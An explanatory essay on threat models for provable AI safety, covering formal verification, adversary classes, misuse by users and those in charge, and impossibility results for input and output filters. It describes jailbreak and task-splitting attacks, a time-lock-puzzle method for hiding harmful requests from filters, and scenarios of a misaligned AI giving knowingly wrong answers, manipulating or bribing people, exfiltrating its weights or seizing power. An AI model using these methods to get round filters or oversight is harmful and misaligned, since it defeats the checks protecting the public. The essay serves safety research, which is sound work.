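# Threat models for provable AI safety: superintelligent adversaries and human misuse

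## What provable safety promises, and what a threat model is

Provable AI safety is a research programme that tries to prove claims about an AI system's safety mathematically, or to prove an upper bound on the chance of harm, in a form that a simple program can check. Developers today rely mostly on testing, in which they run a model on many inputs, ask people to attack it, and fix the failures they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers can miss serious failures. They cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users bypassed within a day of its release despite several months of detailed evaluation. A proof, if one can be found, also covers inputs that nobody tested.

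A safety proof holds only under stated conditions, and one of those conditions is a description of who might try to cause a failure. The debate is mostly about two such adversaries. One is a person who uses an AI system to do harm, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen. The other is an AI system far more capable than people that works against them. A proof would have to establish very different things for each.

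### A small proof, and why checking is cheap

Formal verification means proving that a program or a piece of hardware meets a written specification. Suppose two motors, A and B, drive the same shaft, which snaps if they ever turn in opposite directions. A control program stores each motor's direction as 1 (forward), 0 (stopped) or −1 (reverse), and both start at 0. Orders arrive one at a time, and each names a motor and a direction. If the other motor is turning opposite to the ordered direction, the program stops the named motor. Otherwise, it sets the named motor to the ordered direction.

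The specification is that A × B never equals −1. At the start the product is 0. After any order, the named motor is either stopped or turning in the ordered direction. If it is stopped, its value is 0 and so is the product. If it is turning, the other motor is either stopped or turning the same way, so the product is 0 or 1. This proves that the product is never −1.

There are six possible orders, so there are 6^100 possible sequences of a hundred orders, more than 10^77, which is too many to test. The proof covers every sequence, whether a child, a vandal or a machine cleverer than any person chose it. But the proof is only about two numbers in a computer's memory. If an electrician has wired motor B backwards, the shaft will snap even though the numbers agree.

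The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on security, calls this kind of rule an integrity property, meaning that some observable "bad thing" never happens. A system can satisfy such rules by doing nothing. A controller that never starts either motor obeys this one, and Schneider notes that a system that does nothing also leaks no secrets. A specification therefore usually has to demand some useful behaviour as well.

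Real programs are much harder than this. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto by a physicist and an AI researcher, cites the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that took "gargantuan effort" to write and verify. Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one means searching an enormous space. Breaking a proof into separate parts helps a lot, since two searches of 2^20 candidates each cover about two million in total, while one search of 2^40 covers about a trillion. A proof checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for MetaMath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python, and its running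 time is proportional to the length of the proof.

This matters for AI because nobody then has to trust whoever found the proof. If a hostile AI system submits a false proof, it will fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people don't have to understand a valid proof either, as long as they understand the few hundred lines of the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore lets AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. They conceded in 2023 that automated provers were not yet good enough for the plan, but expected them to improve quickly. Even with better provers, people would still have to decide what to prove.

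### Two founding texts

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal uses proof-carrying code, which is software that can produce on demand a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. The receiving machine checks the proof before it runs the code. They trace this idea to George Necula's 1998 thesis. Provable contracts extend it to physical actions by having secure hardware check that an action complies with a formal specification before it takes place. A DNA synthesiser under such a contract would make nothing without a valid proof of safety. These components rest on provably compliant hardware, such as a chip that can run only certified code. The proposal also includes contracts that govern other contracts, which might set a voting procedure for changing the rules.

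Their subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability). The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it. This is right for a finite machine, even without Gödel, because a list of every state the machine can reach either contains a violation or is itself a proof. But the list may be far too long to write down, so an engineer's failure to find a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists. Their case therefore depends mainly on their other argument, which is that an adversary can manufacture or manipulate any evidence weaker than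 a proof. "Any" seems too strong to me, since evidence varies a lot in how hard it is to fake, but the argument does explain why they would go to such lengths to get proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, define a wider family of approaches that they call guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). A GS AI system has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the motor example, the specification is the rule about A × B, and the verifier is whatever checks the short proof. The world model is missing, and would describe how the wiring connects the two stored numbers to the steel shaft. In one of their own examples, screening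 DNA orders, the specification requires rejecting sequences that could go into a pathogen. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is much harder to write down than a wiring diagram.

Tegmark and Omohundro have the more ambitious goal: they want every deployed AGI to consist of proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept proved bounds on probability and some weaker guarantees, and they count a verified kill switch as a useful partial success even if the larger plan fails.

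### The parts of a threat model

Another of their examples is an AI system that translates C programs into Rust. Its world model includes what an attacker can and cannot do, which is part of a threat model. A threat model states what needs protection (the asset), from whom, and what that adversary wants, knows, can reach and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the adversary by goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, uses similar headings. For a proof, it helps to divide capabilities into access and resources, and to start with the asset.

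Designers misidentify the asset surprisingly often. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a prepaid electricity meter that took tokens bought in a shop. The designers protected the amount of money encoded in the token but not the tariff, so fraudsters could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

The adversary's goal determines which failures a defender must guard against. A malware author wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, but may have no use for a detector that flags a harmless program as malicious. A defender who can rule out adversaries who want such false alarms has less to prove.

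Security engineers usually make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Researchers call an adversary with full knowledge and access "white-box" and one with neither "no-box". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes these two extremes and the grades between them.

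A threat model should list access separately from knowledge, because two people with the same knowledge may have access to very different parts of a system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, contrasts attackers who feed misleading inputs to a deployed system with attackers who planted a hidden trigger during training. It concludes that success rates from such different attacks are not comparable.

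An attacker's resources include money, talent, time and computing power. Fred Schneider adds that passion can substitute for funding, and that devising an attack may take far more resources than launching it, so one expert can package an attack for thousands of people who could never have invented it. A designer therefore can't rely much on the typical attacker's limited skill.

### The form of a security claim

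Put together, these entries define an adversary class, the set of all adversaries within the stated limits. Cryptographers then make claims of the following general form:

For every adversary in class C, the probability of success is at most ε.

Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, also define "success", using an attack game between the adversary and a challenger. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. The challenger gives the adversary either the generator's output or truly random bits, and the adversary outputs 0 or 1. The adversary's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 in the two cases. Under Wu's definition in *Cryptographic Definitions*, the generator is secure if this advantage is negligible for all efficient adversaries. "Negligible" means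 that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of the seed, and "efficient" means, roughly, that the adversary's running time grows no faster than some polynomial.

Without the word "efficient", C would contain adversaries with unlimited computing power, and the claim would be false for every generator. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has 256. An unlimited adversary can run the generator on all 2^128 seeds and answer 1 if the string it received is among the results. It always answers 1 when the string came from the generator. For a truly random string, it answers 1 with probability at most 2^128/2^256, or 2^−128. Its advantage is therefore at least 1 − 2^−128, however the generator is designed.

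With the motors, a larger class leaves the old proof valid but makes it insufficient:

| Adversary class | What the designer has to prove |
|---|---|
| Anyone who can send orders | No sequence of orders makes A × B equal −1 |
| Anyone who can also replace the software | The controller runs only the verified program |
| Anyone who can also open the casing | Tampering with the wiring stops both motors |

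Each row adds to the difficulties in the rows above it. In the top row, the proof already covers every possible order, so the difficulty depends on the adversary's access and hardly at all on its intelligence.

Stating the class of attacks a defence covers also makes the claim refutable. If a defender claims that an image classifier withstands any change below a certain size, under a specified measure, then an attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack outside the limit may show that the defence is of little practical use, but Carlini and colleagues insist that it does not break the defence. They acknowledge that the usual limits on image changes match real threats poorly, but researchers keep using them because they are precise enough to work with.

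### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening an ant farm with a friend and finding a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card. Engineers ordinarily think about how to make a thing work, while the security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make it fail, assuming that a person with a motive is already looking for a way.

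That assumption changes how likely a failure is. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes a hypothetical system that takes one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them trigger a fault. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not reveal the fault before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the system doesn't choose inputs at random and may find one of the bad ones directly. Random testing can also miss far more common faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

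An attacker can also make redundancy less effective. If two components each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this calculation for, among other things, a set of models that screen for malicious inputs. They state that the failures must be independent, but an attacker can make them coincide. Fred Schneider observes that physically separate copies of a system tend to break down independently, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others.

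MIRI's dialogue describes imagining attacks as the easier half of the mindset. The harder half is removing assumptions that an attack could exploit. A programmer worried about theft of a password file might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide a second one. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can compare with what a user types but cannot feasibly turn back into the password. This design doesn't depend on the file staying secret, though a weak password or a thief who can read the computer's working memory may still defeat it.

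Fred Schneider argues that a designer need not remove every vulnerability, only those that the expected adversaries could exploit, although he warns that future attackers may be able to exploit vulnerabilities that today's cannot. Following this advice requires an estimate of what the adversary can do. Designers can consult a long record of human attackers, but for a hostile AGI, Tegmark and Omohundro can offer only a lower bound, which is whatever present systems can already do.

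## The adversaries a provable-safety programme has to consider

Suppose a company runs a model that can design proteins, and puts a filter in front of it to block dangerous designs. A stranger with an account can send the model any request, but only through the filter. Someone who steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it at home with no filter. An engineer at the company may be able to switch the filter off, her employer can order her to, and a government may be able to order the employer. The model itself may be working against all of them, and could try to talk the engineer into helping it. A bug in the filter could also let a dangerous design reach a customer without anyone intending it.

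If the company proves that the filter blocks every dangerous design, whatever the prompt, it has ruled out the bug and stopped the stranger. The proof also holds against the model, provided that the model can't tamper with the filter and that the harm it intends is a protein design. But the proof doesn't stop the thief, who has no filter to get past, or the engineer, the employer and the government, who can remove the filter.

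Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proofs about the model when people use it over the internet, since no user can make it do something it provably cannot do. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they rely on hardware that runs only programs that meet its specification. They cite a Meta language model whose weights were leaked within a week of being shared with academic researchers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights to abuse a stolen model. These are the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power, which is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The report leaves out models whose developers have already published the weights, because there is no value in guarding one copy when anyone can get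 another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access as a thief.

### Who or what drives the harm

Google DeepMind's researchers sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because different actors call for different defences. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker has it attack critical infrastructure.
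- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that survive its overseers' scrutiny.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented it.

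Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include a model with an instinctive bias and a model that training has taught to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good. A misaligned AI in this sense need not be scheming. The distinction hardly matters for a proof about outputs, since a guarantee that covers every possible output applies to sincere and scheming models alike. *AI Neorealism*, a post that proposes a threat model for existential safety, similarly sets aside talk of deceptive agents hidden inside a model and considers only whether the model produces capable but misaligned outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

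Mistakes involve no adversary, and Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them about as well as it handles human error. Their remedies include a shield that verifies the safety of an AI system's actions. This is close to what the provable-safety literature calls a gate, a checkpoint that an action must pass before it takes effect. Accidents can still defeat a proof whose world model is wrong, as when an electrician mistakenly wires a motor backwards and a shaft snaps.

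Structural risks are harder to fit into a claim that begins "for every adversary". *AI Neorealism* describes an "economic squeeze", in which AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through transactions that are each harmless on their own. A gate that inspected transactions one at a time would approve them all. A specification would have to limit how much AI systems could acquire in total, and someone would have to set that limit.

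The four areas also leave a gap. Misuse and misalignment are both defined as harm against the developer's intent, so if the head of an AI company tells its model to help him seize power and the model obeys, the harm is neither. It also isn't a mistake, and it is hardly structural, since changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and are not exhaustive.

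### How much an attacker can bring

Intent says little about strength. With the help of 32 expert interviews, RAND sorted attacks on AI companies into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended the scheme from weights to know-how about training and design, and kept the tiers unchanged. Each tier covers operations up to roughly the following size:

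| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, insiders |
| OC4 | A hundred, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
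| OC5 | A thousand, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. The two need separate treatment in a proof, because a theorem that no outsider can log in without valid credentials doesn't cover an employee who has them.

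RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that the overall chance of success is higher when many attempts are likely. It estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If an attacker made a hundred independent attempts on one target, each with a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A claim that the probability of success is at most ε therefore has to specify whether ε applies to one attempt or to all of them together.

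RAND also describes a matching security level for each tier. A system at the lowest level "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at the highest "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. These expert judgements about bundles of security measures are much weaker than proofs, but they indicate how little confidence experienced people have in conventional security against a determined state.

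The tiers classify attackers by people, months and dollars, which are poor measures of an AI. Shah and colleagues model a misaligned AI as an untrusted insider, which would put it in OC3 in RAND's scheme. They also suggest that merely automating present human abilities, at greater scale and speed, could achieve more than people do. An AI of that kind would be an insider with at least the skills of OC5, perhaps without the need to employ a thousand people.

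### People and AI acting together

Tegmark and Omohundro want to protect weapons sites and biological laboratories from the two main adversaries, malicious AGIs and "AGI-enabled malicious humans", and they propose the same mechanism against both. A DNA synthesiser that requires a proof of safety applies the same check whether a terrorist, an AI or a careless student sent the order.

*AI Neorealism* lists both misuse and power-seeking, in which an AI takes power for itself, as routes to catastrophe. The others it lists are the economic squeeze, persuasion so effective that people adopt an AI's goals, and a security dilemma in which AI-enabled militaries strike first because they cannot trust one another. The post doesn't rely on the observed tendencies of today's neural networks, since those might change abruptly as models grow. It leaves open the possibility of hiding facts about the world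 from an arbitrarily powerful model. As a threat model, it puts no firm limit on the adversary's intelligence but may limit its knowledge.

Human and AI adversaries can also work together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. They expect that combining defences against misuse and misalignment will usually be productive, but they leave room for measures specific to such alliances. Those measures would be useful to a company that relies on human reviewers to catch a misaligned model and on the model's refusals to stop a malicious employee, because it loses both checks if the employee and the model work together.

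The person may not start out malicious. Tegmark and Omohundro think AGIs will probably be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that giving a small group great power makes its members targets. Spies use similar methods. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. Experts consulted in workshops by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most worrying category for the theft of know-how. An AI with money and a way to send messages could try any of these methods, and it would gain the access of everyone it won over.

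Human adversaries can also help create an AI adversary or give it power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who poison a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets in response to a trigger. And a person who tried to seize power with AI would have to trust it with a great deal, at a time when letting other people check it would be most dangerous for him. If the AI was misaligned, it might use the coup to take power for itself.

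### Misuse by those in charge

People who control an AI system can misuse it without having to break in. A head of government could use it to stage a coup from within and then watch the population far more closely than any police force can today. The head of an AI company could use it to gain power over everyone else. These people are already powerful, unlike a terrorist who starts out weak and becomes much more dangerous with AI, and it might give them an advantage that nobody could reverse.

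That possible permanence is one reason to think authorised misuse is the larger danger. The other is that the usual defences do little to prevent it. Securing the weights against theft doesn't restrict how their owner uses them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests restrains the public, but the developer can train another version that doesn't refuse. RAND's analysis of theft mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, and RAND cautions that companies will have a much harder time where intelligence services use the power of the state in their own country.

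Refusals may still help against a chief executive. If the standard model refuses blatantly harmful orders, he needs a version without refusals, and the company can require several colleagues to approve access to it. A plot then needs more people, any of whom might expose it. But the approvals have to be in place before he wants to get round them, and he must lack the authority to abolish them. This arrangement also does little about requests that look routine. A ruler who wants to find dissidents could ask for millions of ordinary summaries of private messages, and checks on disloyal staff don't help when the surveillance is official policy.

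Some measures against theft could make this problem worse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people know a whole secret. This gives spies fewer people to bribe, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that their employer was planning something terrible.

Whether authorised misuse is the larger danger depends on how likely such a seizure of power is compared with mass terrorism or an AI takeover, and these likelihoods are very hard to estimate. But whatever these likelihoods are, security against outsiders does not restrain the owner, so a provable-safety programme needs more than passwords and locked server rooms.

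### Who writes the rules

A guarantee can constrain even the hardware's owner, provided the owner cannot change the rules alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check what they do and block what the rules forbid. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. With a quorum, the chips might block a large new training run until several states approved it. Petrie and colleagues want the device to resist state-level attackers, and recommend hardware enforcement for cases where deterrence fails, either because terrorists are indifferent to punishment or because a state is strong enough to resist it. Tegmark and Omohundro's contracts about contracts, which include voting procedures, could also prevent an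 owner from changing the rules alone.

A higher quorum makes harmful rule changes harder to pass but useful ones easier to block. If k of n parties must agree to change a rule, someone who wants a harmful change needs k votes, while n − k + 1 parties can block a useful one. Each extra vote needed to pass a change therefore reduces the number needed to block one by one vote. With five states and a unanimity rule, a harmful change needs all five, but any one of them can veto an urgent repair. With a threshold of three, it takes three states to do either. An AI that works by persuasion also has to win over k parties instead of one.

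Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they receive a firmware update every three months or so. If the updates also needed every state's signature, any one state could veto an update by withholding its signature, and so shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose falling back on a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights.

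Whoever designs or makes the hardware could also sabotage it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they expect a hidden flaw in a physical casing to be even harder to spot. Their remedies include having rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, so that the device locks if the outputs differ. They also propose testing one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped in a thousand compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But a state that wants to extract a single powerful model may need only one compromised device, which this test would have a 0.1% chance of picking, so other layers of inspection would have to find it.

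Even if hardware provably follows a voting rule, who gets a vote is a political choice, and protection against authorised misuse depends on it. A quorum of states protects each state from the others but does much less to protect their citizens. For example, five governments that all wanted to spy on their own people could unanimously vote to allow it. Tegmark and Omohundro write that safety standards would be "agreed upon by society", and compare the process to drug approval, in which companies must satisfy government-appointed experts. They also suggest that a contract might have to obey local laws, but a government that has seized power writes those laws. They concede that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

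The table below shows what each adversary starts with. The last column lists candidate guarantees, which engineers would still have to build and prove.

| Adversary | Access | What it can alter | Guarantee that could bind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Prompts and outputs | Its own inputs | A bound on harmful outputs that covers every prompt |
| Weight thief, or user of an open-weight model | A full copy of the weights | The model and all the software around it | Chips that run only certified programs; gates on physical steps such as DNA synthesis |
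| Insider | Some internal systems | Whatever its permissions cover | Verified access controls; approval by several people |
| Developer | Everything it builds and runs | The model, the specification and its own gates | Hardware rules that it cannot change alone |
| State | Companies, factories and laws on its territory | Hardware during manufacture; the law | Tamper-resistant hardware whose rules need other states' consent |
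| Misaligned AI | The tools and data it receives, and whatever it can break into | Its outputs, and any system that it can write to | A gate outside its reach that checks its actions |
| AI acting through people | That of everyone it persuades or pays | Whatever those people can alter | Rules that need more consenting parties than it can win over |
| None (accident) | Not applicable | Nothing deliberately | A bound on failures, given an accurate world model |

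## Human misuse: what would have to be proved

To prove that a hosted model gives no harmful output for any prompt, someone first has to define harmful output. Suppose a user asks how to open a common type of door lock without the key. A landlord who has locked herself out and a burglar need the same answer, and the burglar can copy the landlord's request word for word. If the specification judges only the text, the model must either refuse the landlord or help the burglar. The two differ only in what they intend to do afterwards. A world model could in principle include those intentions, but the developer would have to infer them from a few typed lines, and the burglar has good reason to lie.

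Dual-use knowledge, which can serve both good and bad ends, causes a further problem when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Many of its components are ordinary, since a backup program also finds and encrypts files. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can ask for each one in a separate conversation without any single answer breaking a rule. A proof that every answer is permissible therefore doesn't show that a user can't combine several of them into something harmful.

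*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" wants the model to produce a particular forbidden text, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something, and succeeds to the extent that the model's answers increase his confidence in the truth. The paper scores an attack by p × log(p/p₀), where p₀ and p are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore scores a hundred times as high as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

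In one experiment, a small language model tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry by consulting a larger model, while a filter screened both the questions and the replies. One attack method, a known jailbreak, rephrased the forbidden question until a version got through. The other, splitting, asked innocuous sub-questions and combined the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting scored 0.95 on the biology questions and the jailbreak scored 0.43. Splitting also set off the filter less often, about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.15. It scored higher in all four comparisons, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. Picking the right option in a quiz is much easier than making a weapon, so the result is weak evidence of how dangerous the leaked knowledge was. It shows that a filter can work as designed on most messages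 and still let the answer through.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testing may show that a model almost never complies. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a very low compliance rate offers little protection against someone who chooses the prompt.

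They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. The ill-behaved source has a weight of α and the well-behaved source has the rest. Without a prompt, a model with an α of one in a million draws on the ill-behaved source about once in a million times. But a prompt changes the weights, in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the attacker writes sentences that the ill-behaved source would be much likelier to produce, each sentence multiplies the odds that the continuation comes from that source too. Wolf and colleagues write β for the least evidence that an average sentence of this kind provides, on a logarithmic scale. They prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part, where ε is the remaining gap:

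(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, an α of one in a million gives a length of about four sentences. If the developer makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the length rises to about seven. The developer could also generate a thousand answers and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds less than a sentence and a half.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They couldn't extract the model's ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with text from the copy. The theory predicted that the original would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. They tested mild behaviours, such as being disagreeable. They also conjecture, based on some evidence, that training a model to behave well makes the bad behaviour rarer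 but raises β, which would make each hostile sentence more effective.

The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero, that the ill-behaved source stays bad whatever the prompt, and that hostile sentences keep providing evidence however long the prompt grows. It also assumes fixed weights and no intervention from outside the model. It would not apply if a developer removed the behaviour completely, limited the length of prompts, or added some other control. The theorem is also about how a model behaves, and a model that has become willing to help with chemistry may still get the chemistry wrong. But measuring how rarely a model misbehaves can't provide a guarantee for every prompt, because no number of tests can show that α is exactly zero.

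### Filters around the model

A developer who can't rely on the model's refusals can screen its inputs and outputs. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) distinguish rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. A program can easily check form, for example whether the text contains a phrase from a list. The paper gives two reasons why no filter can always correctly answer questions about meaning, such as whether the text tells someone how to commit a crime.

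By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into malware and harmless software. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, and it rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter that rejects whatever it can't classify may wrongly reject many harmless programs, but it can still be proved never to pass a harmful one.

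Their other argument is that a user can get the model to encode its answer. If the user knows how to decode it, the encoded answer is as dangerous as the original. Any innocent-looking string stands for a dangerous one in some code, so a filter that checks only the output, without access to the code, would have to block everything to guarantee that no dangerous answer gets through. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code exactly. In practice the developer can also read the request, where the user may have had to explain the code. But the explanation may be a program, and in general the only way to find out what a program will produce is to run it.

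Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter whose designers could experiment on the model beforehand. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Someone who knows n's two prime factors can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, however many computers they have.

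The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like a string of random bits. The attacker gives these bits to a program that writes ordinary-looking prompts, which uses them in place of random bits to choose between plausible next words. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

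This proves that no fast external filter can make some models safe, but not that any deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Even so, an honest developer would have no reason to build a model that searches prompts for hidden puzzles. A saboteur might, and so might a misaligned AI that helped train its successor. The result is a more serious problem for someone filtering an untrusted model than for someone protecting an honestly trained model from its users.

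Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filtering outputs, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harm emerges only when someone acts on them. One of their examples is a complex plan for cutting a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The result doesn't describe a user who decodes a secret message, because the hidden content would take far too long to unlock.

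These theorems do not rule out a filter that allows only inputs and outputs approved in advance, an option that Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Ball and colleagues require their prompt filter to accept a large and varied range of innocent prompts. A railway company could run a chatbot that replies only with sentences from a list of a thousand, and prove that it never produces anything else, but nobody could use that chatbot to write a program or learn biology.

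### Limiting how much leaks

Glukhov and colleagues (2024) also give a way to bound what an inferential adversary learns. For each question, the system returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing answer leaks an expected amount L, setting t to ε/L keeps the expected leak per question at or below ε. Over k questions, the total expected leak is at most kε if the answers are independent, but the bound is larger if they reinforce one another.

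Suppose a developer wants to let an attacker ask a hundred questions and leak no more in total than one worst-case answer would. Then ε is L/100 and t is 1%, so the system replies to one question in a hundred. The developer could apply this only to sensitive subjects, but honest researchers in those subjects would lose almost all use of the model. Also, k counts every question one attacker asks, across all his accounts. If he opens ten accounts and the developer can't tell that they all belong to him, the bound becomes ten times weaker.

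To calculate L, the developer would also need a list of the questions that malicious people want answered and a set of assumptions about what those people already believe. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the bound follows once both are given, but supplying them for a subject as broad as biology seems very hard.

### Verified guardrail classifiers

Many companies screen prompts and answers with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that scores how harmful a text is. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three guardrail classifiers that they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not write down the set of all harmful texts, so they applied the verification to a later stage of the process.

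A classifier of this kind first turns a text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fed in 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around the resulting points. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box lies at a corner that they can calculate directly. For example, in two dimensions with weights 2 and −1, if the first number runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2 (leaving out a constant that the classifier adds). If the lowest-scoring corner is above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box.

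All three classifiers failed because each box contained points that scored below the threshold, even when the researchers replaced one large box with several smaller ones. This result adds little to ordinary testing, which was enough to expose the failure because some of the toxic texts inside the boxes had already scored between 0.002 and 0.070. The boxes were also loose. In a check on unseen texts, many of those that fell inside GPT-2's single box were harmless (its precision was only 56%). The researchers also can't turn a failing point back into text, so they can't tell whether it corresponds to anything a person could type.

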